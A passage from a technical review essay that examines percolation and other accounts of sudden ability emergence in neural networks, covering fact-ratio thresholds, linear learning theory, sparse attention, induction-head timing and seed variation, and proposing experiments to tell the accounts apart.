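Nobody has measured $p$ for a natural dataset either, and its definition makes this difficult. A complicated enough function could give the right output for every input, and then all neighbours would have a bond. The value of $p$ therefore depends on which functions count as simple enough. Brill argues that useful datasets should lie near the threshold, because data far below it allow only memorisation and data far above it take too long to learn. This is a plausible argument about which data people choose, but Brill acknowledges that nothing in the model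 pushes data towards the threshold.

Sudden abilities can arise in this model when the training set first includes a cluster, or when the network first becomes large enough to learn it. No new connection forms in either case. If cluster sizes fall as $k^{-2}$, the cluster with rank 100 needs about 100 times as many examples as the one with rank 10, so some abilities would arrive much later than others. But Brill expects the network to learn each cluster gradually once it starts, and to learn many in parallel, so even an ability that depends on one cluster might improve smoothly.

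### From clusters to features

*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2025) uses the same grid to predict what a network represents internally. Context features identify which cluster an input belongs to, such as French text or Go code. Component features give the input's position within that cluster. Surface features, a third and smaller group, exploit regularities in the format itself. At or below the threshold, a network should need many context and component features. Just above it, a few of each should be enough. Far above it, the network should need many component features and no context features.

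Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a network's activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time, should therefore work well mainly for data at or below the threshold. Brill also notes that larger autoencoders often split one feature into several finer ones, as expected if clusters contain smaller clusters. However, almost any hierarchy of concepts would have the same effect.

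Brill predicts more specifically that component features should need about four dimensions, the fractal dimension of the clusters. The known examples do not fit this very well, because researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week and the months as circles. Brill acknowledges the contrast. The paper reports no new experiments.

### Reasoning as a walk between concepts

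Reasoning language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct final answers. *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning as a random walk on a network of concepts. A concept is a short run of text whose tokens follow one another almost with certainty, and an edge is a possible move from one concept to another.

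The simulation has 8,000 nodes with five edges each. A walk starts at a question node and succeeds if it reaches the answer node within 200 steps. At every training step, the program samples 10,000 walks and makes the moves in the more successful ones more likely. With five edges per node, nearly all nodes can reach one another before training begins. Training changes how likely the walker is to take a useful edge, so this is not a percolation-type connectivity threshold.

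The share of successful walks rose steeply after about 30 training steps. At the same time, the variance in walk length peaked, and the frequency of long walks fell with length $L$ as about $L^{-0.16}$. Cai and colleagues interpret these results as signs of a continuous phase transition.

There are simpler explanations than a critical point. If half the walks have found a route of 7 steps while the other half wander for 150, the variance is high, and it falls once nearly all walks take the short route. The power law is also weak evidence, because an exponent of 0.16 makes walks of 10 steps only 1.6 times as common as walks of 200, and many slowly falling curves would look similar over that range. Tests on larger networks could show whether the transition sharpens with size, but Cai and colleagues describe only one size.

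They also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on a single addition of seven-digit numbers in base 7. Its accuracy on 128 new sums peaked at about 7%, around the time it learned the training example, and then declined. In a second experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simpler cases of a calculation from quantum physics. Its success rate on harder cases, which were not in its training data, rose from 0.9% to 9.5%. These results suggest that stopping training at the right moment helps. But a model that overfits a single example should generalise best partway through training whether or not it passes a critical point.

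*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that learn many problems at once. Each node now stands for all the text prefixes after which the model makes practically the same predictions. If two problems need the same move from a shared node, training strengthens that move and their routes merge. If they need different moves, the model usually keeps only one and forgets how to solve the other problem. The routes therefore form a tree, with many of them merging on the way to the answers.

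In the simulation, several small trees had formed by step 20. By step 50 one was dominant, and by step 800 they had joined into a single tree. Its average degree was about 2, as in any large tree, because a tree with $n$ nodes always has $n-1$ edges. The value is therefore unrelated to a percolation threshold. The edges also do not appear at random, because the rewards select them. Hu and colleagues compare the process to the freezing of a supercooled liquid, which is a discontinuous transition, whereas the earlier paper describes a continuous one. Neither paper calculates where a threshold should lie.

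As the tree grows during training to cover more problems, its routes should become longer, since it has no shortcuts. Correct answers first became shorter and then longer in the simulation, in a Transformer with about 14,000 parameters that solved a sliding puzzle, and in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers could observe the network of states directly in the simulation and the puzzle, but for the language model they inferred the tree from its learning curves.

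They also interrupted the language model's training with a short period in which it imitated its own correct solutions. This improved later results if it came while the routes were supposed to compete most strongly. At step 400, when the tree should already have been fixed, it caused a sharp drop in performance, and further training only restored the earlier level. The timing fits the tree account, but a similar result could be expected under any account in which a model becomes less flexible during training.

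### The ratio of inferred to stated facts

Answering a question such as "In which city is Anna's employer based?" requires two facts: who Anna's employer is and where that employer is based. Researchers represent such facts as a knowledge graph, in which the nodes are entities such as people, companies and cities, and each edge is a stated fact. Two consecutive edges give an inferred fact. Researchers vary $\phi$, the ratio of inferred to stated facts in the training data.

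Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that Transformers learned to answer new two-step questions only when the ratio $\phi$ was above about 5.4, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). The networks improved through grokking, and the figure comes from experiments, not a theory. In *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), Abramov and colleagues define the ratio separately for each relation, such as "works for", and describe the thresholds as approximate and dependent on the architecture. By their definition, a network can generalise across a whole knowledge graph only if the ratio for every relation exceeds the minimum.

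Natural data often fall far short of the threshold. The ratio is about 0.5 in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of multi-step questions. Abramov and colleagues added edges to its graph until the ratio reached 6.25, and the network then generalised to new combinations of facts that it had already used in other inferences.

The ratio $\phi$ is closely related to percolation, although the threshold of 5.4 does not come from percolation theory. If the training data contain every possible two-step inference, $\phi$ is the number of two-edge paths divided by the number of edges, which is the average number of edges that continue from the end of a given edge. In a large random graph, a giant component first appears when this average reaches 1. If the training data contain only some of the inferences, the average must be even higher to produce the same $\phi$. A random graph with a ratio of 5.4 is therefore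 far above its percolation threshold, so connectivity alone cannot explain why generalisation starts there. A more likely reason is that when each fact takes part in many inferences, a general method for combining facts becomes more useful than memorising answers.

Even at a ratio of 6.25, the network failed on questions whose two facts had never been used in any inference during training. Both facts were in the training data, so the graph contained a path to the answer. The task differs from matching descriptors to entities, but the result is evidence against the general idea that a network can make an inference whenever a path exists.

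### Connectivity in a model's vocabulary

Yuan-Chao Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, applied a percolation criterion to six already trained language models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. The nodes of each graph are the tokens in a model's vocabulary, which number 128,000 to 201,000. An edge joins two tokens if the lists of numbers that represent them at the model's input are similar enough. Hu varied the cut-off for similarity, which changes the graph but not the model.

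He chose a cut-off close to the value at which the mean degree is 1, the threshold of an ordinary random graph. He calls this a reference point and says it is not a critical point. In the real vocabularies, the largest component contains half of the tokens only at a mean degree of about 6 to 11, compared with 1.4 in a random graph. The degrees also roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 2.19, and an infinitely large random network with that degree distribution would have a threshold of zero.

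The text the models generate does not follow the edges of the graph. Between 0.07% and 9.1% of consecutive tokens were neighbours in the graph, and in five of the six models the share was lower than when Hu shuffled the same tokens. Hu also made a small change to one model's input representations that removed 92% of the edges. On two prompts, the statistics of its text were indistinguishable from those after a random change of the same size, which removed only 9%. The graph is useful for describing which parts of the vocabulary a text uses, but it does not determine the next token. It also gives no evidence on whether entity–property pairs percolate during training, because similarity between tokens is a different kind of connection from the one between an entity and its properties.

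### Derived thresholds, fitted thresholds and analogies

Some work on emergence uses graphs for other purposes. Arora and Goyal, for example, use random graphs to link skills to texts. Zhilin Zhao's book *From Approximation to Emergence* has a chapter on emergence and phase transitions, but Zhao describes its contribution as mainly a synthesis and comparison of existing results. The table compares the accounts that specify a graph.

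| Type of threshold | Account | Nodes and edges | What varies | Threshold | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | Lubana and colleagues | Entities and properties; seen pairs | Training iterations | About $\sqrt{\lvert E\rvert\lvert K\rvert}$ seen pairs | Small Transformers |
| Derived | Brill | Possible inputs; bonds between neighbours with interchangeable functions | Share of bonds in the dataset | $1/(2d-1)$ | Simulated clusters, without neural networks |
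| Fitted | Wang and colleagues; *Grokking in the Wild* | Entities; stated facts | Ratio of inferred to stated facts | About 5.4, depending on the architecture | Transformers |
| Analogy | Cai and colleagues | Concepts; possible moves | Training steps | None calculated | A simulation and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Analogy | Hu and colleagues | States with the same predictions; likely moves | Training steps | None calculated | A simulation, a puzzle and a model with 1.5 billion parameters |
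| Analogy | Yuan-Chao Hu | Tokens; similar input representations | Similarity cut-off | Mean degree of 1, borrowed from random graphs | Six finished language models |

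## Other causes of sudden learning

Neural networks also learn abruptly in settings where no graph crosses a threshold. The closest alternative to percolation is a theory of how networks learn which items have which properties, and it predicts almost the same square-root delay in the formal language. Other studies explain the timing by how long a Transformer takes to find the few words in its input that matter. That time depends on the training method and chance as well as the data.

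### Learning one mode at a time

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by two tables of weights in turn. The input is an item, such as a canary, and the network has to produce the item's properties, such as being able to fly. One table could compute anything that two can, but two tables learn differently, and the paper gives an exact solution to the equations that describe how they learn.

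Their solution breaks the table of items and properties into modes, using the singular value decomposition. A mode is a pattern of items and properties that go together, with a strength $s$ that measures how much of the table it accounts for. For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one strong mode separates the animals from the plants. Weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. During training, the network's own version of a mode grows from a small starting value $a_0$ to $s$:

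$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a time constant inversely proportional to the learning rate (the size of each training step). With $s = 1$, $\tau = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.001$, the mode reaches 10% of its final strength at time 2.4, 50% at 3.5 and 90% at 4.6. A mode half as strong reaches 50% of its final strength at time 6.2.

The plateau arises because each table of weights learns at a speed proportional to the size of the other. Both are close to zero at first, so they grow slowly, then faster as they get larger. The time to learn a mode is about $(\tau/s)\ln(s/a_0)$, so strong modes come first. A network with only one table of weights has no plateau. If its modes start from zero, they follow $s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$, which rises fastest at the beginning, and strong and weak modes take equally long to learn.

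The S-shaped curve is smooth everywhere, so it is a crossover, not a phase transition. Smaller starting weights make the rise steeper relative to the length of the plateau, but a larger dataset alone does not.

### The same square-root delay

The theory can be applied to a simplified version of the formal language, in which each sentence links one entity to one of its properties. (What follows is a calculation from the formula, not an experimental result.) Each class then has one strong mode, in which all its entities go with all its properties. The strength of this mode is the average frequency of a valid pair multiplied by the square root of the number of valid pairs in the class. With $C$ equal classes, the whole language has $|E||K|/C$ valid pairs and each class has $|E||K|/C^2$, so

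$$s = \frac{C}{|E||K|} \times \frac{\sqrt{|E||K|}}{C} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E||K|}}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, the learning time is proportional to $1/s$, and therefore to $\sqrt{|E||K|}$. The percolation threshold has the same formula, although this theory does not involve counting edges. The logarithm slightly lowers the exponent for the number of properties, to about 0.4 if a mode starts at 0.001 and closer to 0.5 if it starts lower. Lubana and colleagues could hardly have distinguished these values by eye, so their exponent of 0.5 in free generation is not evidence for percolation over this theory. Both theories also predict that more entities delay the improvement and that the number of classes makes no difference.

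The linear theory has one advantage over percolation, which doesn't explain why the improvement starts at about 80 times the threshold time. In the linear theory, the learning rate and the starting weights multiply the learning time by nearly the same factor in every language. But both are adjustable, so the theory doesn't predict the number 80.

It also doesn't explain the slow rise of the descriptive type check. A mode grows from 10% to 90% of its strength in about as long as its plateau lasted, but the check has reached only about a third after ten times as much training. The Transformer is also not linear, and its optimiser, Adam, rescales every update, which could change the exponent.

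### A small Transformer on 92 sentences

In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) tested whether the same pattern appears in a Transformer with one layer and one attention head. They trained it on 92 sentences such as "robin can fly". Each sentence combined one of eight plants and animals, one of four relations such as "can", and one of 36 last words.

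The network learned in two phases. At first it used only the relation, the word just before the one it had to predict. After "robin has", it predicted things that living things have but ignored the item, "robin". By the end of this phase, the loss from words that did not fit the relation had fallen to about 5.6, summed over all the sentences, but the loss from choosing among the words that did fit was still about 188. The lowest possible loss was 103, because many of the sentences have several correct endings. In the second phase, which was slower, the network began to use the item. The modes appeared in stages, and stronger ones rose earlier and more steeply, as the linear theory predicts.

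Jones and McClelland attribute the difference in speed partly to path length. Information about the relation passes through two weight matrices, while information about the item passes through four. The network learns the formal language in a similar order. It learns that some descriptor follows a linking verb long before it learns to choose one that fits the subject.

The weights that determine where the head attends hardly changed during training. Each sentence contained only one item, so the network didn't have to search for it, and attention could stay evenly divided between the item and the relation. Stage-like learning therefore doesn't require a sudden change in attention. However, the evidence is qualitative, and there were only eight items, compared with 900 entities in the formal language.

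### Predictions on which the accounts differ

The pine, one of the eight items, is the only plant in the data without leaves. The network's probability for "leaves" after "pine has" rose and then fell, because the network learned what plants have in common before it learned what distinguishes a pine from an oak. The linear theory predicts the same rise and fall for unseen pairs in the formal language.

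Standard results on random matrices suggest that, for one class of the base setting, the mode that covers the whole class is roughly three to five times as strong as the modes that record which 270 properties each entity occurs with. So the network should first treat all 1,800 properties of the class alike, and begin to favour the 270 seen with each entity only after three to five times as much training. If it has enough capacity, it should eventually reject the unseen pairs, since they never occur in the text. Percolation predicts the opposite order, in which the network learns seen pairs first and accepts unseen ones when paths connect them. Nothing in the percolation model would make the network reject those unseen pairs later.

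Lubana and colleagues found only a small gap between seen and unseen pairs late in training. This does not rule out the later stage of the linear theory, because their network represents each word with 128 numbers. A linear network of that width could learn at most 128 of the language's 900 modes, which would leave most of the individual pairs unlearned. A better test would be to train wider networks for longer and record the probabilities of seen and unseen pairs at every checkpoint.

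Changing the learning rate would be a simpler test. Halving it doubles $\tau$, so the linear theory predicts that the improvement will take about twice as many sentences. The percolation threshold is a number of seen pairs, so the learning rate doesn't affect it. With Adam the factor might not be exactly two, but a large shift would show that the number of seen pairs alone doesn't determine when the improvement happens.

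### Learning where to look

In most text, unlike in the 92 sentences, a network has to find the relevant word among many others. Zucchet and colleagues, in *The emergence of sparse attention*, built a task in which this search is the main difficulty. The input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors, each a list of $d$ numbers. The correct output is a fixed linear function of only the last vector.

They first analysed a simplified attention layer with one attention score for each position and one table of weights. Attention starts out uniform, so the relevant vector gets only $1/T$ of it, and the weights receive a weak signal. As the weights slowly align with the correct function, attending to the right position begins to reduce the error. Attention then shifts there, which strengthens the signal, and the weights improve faster. This feedback ends the plateau abruptly. The attention scores and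 the weights interact much as two tables of weights do in a deep linear network.

The equations predict a plateau proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$, apart from a logarithm, and simulations closely agreed. Zucchet and colleagues then trained a Transformer with two layers and four heads on a more realistic version of the task. They also trained Transformers on associative recall, in which the input lists pairs of symbols and the network must give the partner of a queried symbol. In all three cases a power law fitted the length of the plateau, but with very different exponents:

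| Setting | Exponent for vector size or vocabulary | Exponent for sequence length or number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified attention layer | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Transformer, same kind of task | 1.29 | 0.80 |
| Transformer, associative recall | 0.79 | 2.25 |

Doubling the number of pairs in associative recall makes the plateau nearly five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the plateau grows so steeply because the network has to learn two sparse attention patterns together.

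The simplified layer gives an exponent of almost exactly 0.5 for vector size, the same as percolation predicts for the number of properties, even though nothing in the layer percolates. The larger exponents also suggest that attention might explain why unscrambling in the formal language is delayed so much more than percolation predicts. To unscramble a sentence, the network must find and copy particular words from the input, as in associative recall. But no exponent for vocabulary in the table is as high as the 1.5 to 2 found for unscrambling, and nobody has tested the explanation on that task.

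Associative recall emerged up to four times sooner when the relevant symbol appeared several times in the same input, and up to twice as soon when a few symbols were queried more often than others across the training data. Zucchet and colleagues measured both speedups on test data without repetition, so the gain extended beyond the repeated cases. Too much repetition led the network to rely on shortcuts that failed on the test data, such as choosing the most frequent value.

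In the percolation model, a repeated pair adds no edge to the graph. If half of the descriptive sentences in the formal language came from a fixed list of a hundred sentences, new pairs would arrive half as fast, and the network would need about twice as many iterations to reach the threshold. If the bottleneck is instead learning where to attend, the same change could make the improvement start earlier. Because these predictions go in opposite directions, the experiment could distinguish the two explanations without measuring an exponent precisely.

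### When induction heads form

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If the text contains "Anna Schmidt" and later "Anna" again, the head raises the probability of "Schmidt". These heads form abruptly early in training, and some researchers think they are mainly responsible for a model's ability to learn from examples in its input.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models on a billion tokens of English web text and measured when these heads form. Their standard model had two layers and about 50 million parameters. They varied the batch size $B$ (the number of text chunks in each update) from 4 to 512, and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens in each chunk) from 4 to 2,048. They took the first bend in a piecewise linear fit as the moment of emergence.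 The number of updates before it was

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

For chunks of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates with a batch size of 16 and 780 with 512. Training with the larger batches takes fewer updates but nearly nine times as many tokens, about 410 million instead of 46 million, so neither the number of updates nor the amount of text alone is enough to predict the timing.

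The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, and the timing varied little when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with two more seeds. Model size had no significant effect between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. (This range is a factor of 140, or just over two orders of magnitude, although they describe it as more than three.) Induction heads never formed when the chunks had 16 tokens or fewer.

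The accounts also differ in their exponent for batch size. If an ability depends only on how much data the network has seen, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates needed, so the exponent is 1. In the linear theory, which assumes small steps along an averaged gradient, batch size makes no difference, so the exponent is 0. The exponent for induction heads is 0.37. If Lubana and colleagues increased their batches from 128 to 512 sentences, percolation predicts that the descriptive type check would start to improve after a quarter as many iterations. Under a law like the one for induction heads, the number would fall only by a factor of 1.7.

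In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, longer sequences delayed associative recall, but Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts made induction heads form earlier. They explain that a longer context makes the right word harder to find, but also provides more tokens in each update and, in natural text, more repeated word pairs. In their experiments, these benefits outweighed the added difficulty.

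They also generated text in which they controlled how often a word recurs and how reliably the same word follows it again. When 10% of the positions held a recurring word, induction heads formed if the same word followed it again at least 30% of the time, but not at 20%. This threshold determines whether the ability forms at all, and it depends on how useful copying is, not on whether a graph is connected.

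### Matrix completion and attention

Gopalani, Lubana and Hu reported in 2024 that matrix completion improved abruptly during training. If every training example is a new table with the same share of hidden entries, this improvement must have a cause other than percolation, because the graphs of known entries are as well connected at the start of training as at the end. This holds even though matrix completion seems to be the best case for percolation, since connectivity limits which missing entries a network can infer.

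Attention is again a likely cause. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* describes a later study by Gopalani and Hu, which found that learning the right attention pattern is a major bottleneck on algorithmic tasks and that biasing the network towards this pattern speeds up training considerably.

*Emergent Capabilities* repeats the intervention on a task in which each of 16 output bits depends on three of 16 input bits. A one-layer Transformer learned this in separate jumps, each solving one output bit. When the researchers added the correct pattern to its attention scores, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned almost at once. They did the same with cellular automata, in which each cell's next state depends on three neighbouring cells. With 512 cells, the network learned immediately when given the pattern but made no progress otherwise.

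The training data were the same with and without the intervention, so the data alone can't explain the delay. This is stronger evidence than a matching power law. The same method would work for the formal language, where researchers could bias attention at the linking verb and the descriptor towards the subject from the start of training. If the score on the descriptive type check then rose after a few hundred iterations, attention would be the cause of the long plateau. If it still didn't rise until about iteration 10,000, the network would have to lack something else, such as repeated exposure to each pair.

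The search seems to take longer when there are more possible attention patterns. The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the inputs, and there are 12,870 ways to choose eight of 16 input bits but only 560 ways to choose three. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post that accompanies the paper, interprets this as a search in which every attention head is a separate attempt. Adding heads helped more than enlarging them, which fits, though heads that were too small could not learn the cellular automata.

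### Differences between random seeds

If each head is an attempt at finding a pattern, the timing should depend on chance. *Emergent Capabilities* tested this on Pythia, the family of open language models that Lubana and colleagues proposed for future work. It used models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. One task was to complete a repeated string of numbers. The researchers recorded the first checkpoint at which the correct next token was the most probable.

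All ten models learned the task at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. Among models of the same size, the ability appeared at very different times, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. In one model with 410 million parameters, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create this jump. However, the checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, too far apart to show the shape of the rise.

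The researchers then copied attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement on the original task and on three others, including identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The recovery is somewhat less surprising because they chose heads that each had a large effect on the same prompt, but it still shows that the earlier model could already do most of the remaining computation.

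The effect of model size is compatible with the finding that induction heads formed at the same time in small and large models, because the two studies measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the best head started to attend to the right place in random repeated text, while the seed study required the right answer to a specific prompt. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 chunks of 2,048 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues' equation predicts that induction heads form after about 390 of the 143,000 updates. A general copying mechanism can therefore exist long before a model uses it successfully on a particular prompt.

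Percolation predicts much less variation between seeds. In a large graph, the threshold is at almost the same number of edges in every run, so networks that see similar amounts of data should improve at about the same time. Lubana and colleagues found little variation between seeds with the formal language, which is consistent with this prediction. But they averaged each score over 1,000 strings, which hides differences in when the network learns individual items. Averaging could even explain the slow rise of the descriptive type check, if the network learns each entity's class abruptly but learns different entities' classes at different times. Separate learning curves for the 900 entities would show whether this happens.

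### A claimed transition in a small language model

Hong and Hong trained a model on Shakespeare's plays with five random seeds. They place a phase transition between epochs 230 and 250, and treat the agreement of several measures as evidence for it. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply.

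Their main evidence is a statistic called the index of dispersion. They divided the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each window, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. The result is 1 for events that occur independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson distribution) and lower for events that occur more regularly. For correct words the index fell from about 1 to well below 1, and for incorrect words it rose from below 1 to about 1.

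Much of this reversal follows from the fixed size of the windows. If each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the index is $1-p$ for correct words and $p$ for incorrect ones. When $p$ rises smoothly from 10% to 80%, the index falls from 0.9 to 0.2 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.8 for incorrect ones. Hong and Hong's other statistic, the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution, also depends on $p$, so the agreement between the measures adds little evidence of a transition.

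The way the model generated text may also have made the change look sharper. Unless stated otherwise, it always wrote the most probable next character. If the probability of continuing a word grows from 49% to 51%, the output can switch from short fragments to longer words, even though the model has hardly changed.

The temporary increase in errors is harder to explain this way. Hong and Hong interpret it as a sign of a discontinuous transition, in which a system must cross a barrier between two states. But a model that starts to write longer words has more ways to misspell them, so it could produce more kinds of error for a while without crossing a barrier. Hong and Hong leave finite-size scaling to future work.

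### Testing percolation on natural text

The Pythia results come from natural language, but copying numbers and identifying indirect objects don't depend on a graph of entities and properties. A test of the percolation account would need to measure, at each checkpoint, the pairs the model has seen, the connections between them, and the probabilities it gives to valid pairs it has not seen.

Counting the pairs requires the training text in the order the model read it, and a rule for deciding when one word describes another that is strict enough to exclude false edges. The researchers would also need people to judge which unseen pairs are valid. The words in the valid and invalid test pairs should be equally common, or the model could tell the pairs apart by word frequency.

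Common words would be little use for measuring the timing, because their giant component could form almost immediately. A class with 1,000 entities and 10,000 properties reaches its threshold at about 3,200 seen pairs. Pythia reads about two million tokens per update, so if one token in 500 completed such a pair, a single update would contain about 4,000 sightings. After update 512, the public checkpoints are mostly 1,000 updates apart, so the test needs rare, specialised vocabulary whose graph joins up only after several thousand updates. It also needs many such classes, because a single threshold that coincided with an improvement would be weak evidence.

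Comparing Pythia models with different seeds and sizes would then help identify the cause. If the connections in the data set the timing, each class's improvement should follow its threshold in every model, regardless of size or starting weights. If the models have to discover an attention pattern first, the timing should vary between seeds even when they have seen the same pairs, and larger models should tend to improve earlier. The researchers could also calculate the strongest modes of the same table of pairs and check whether they predict the timing better than the giant component does.
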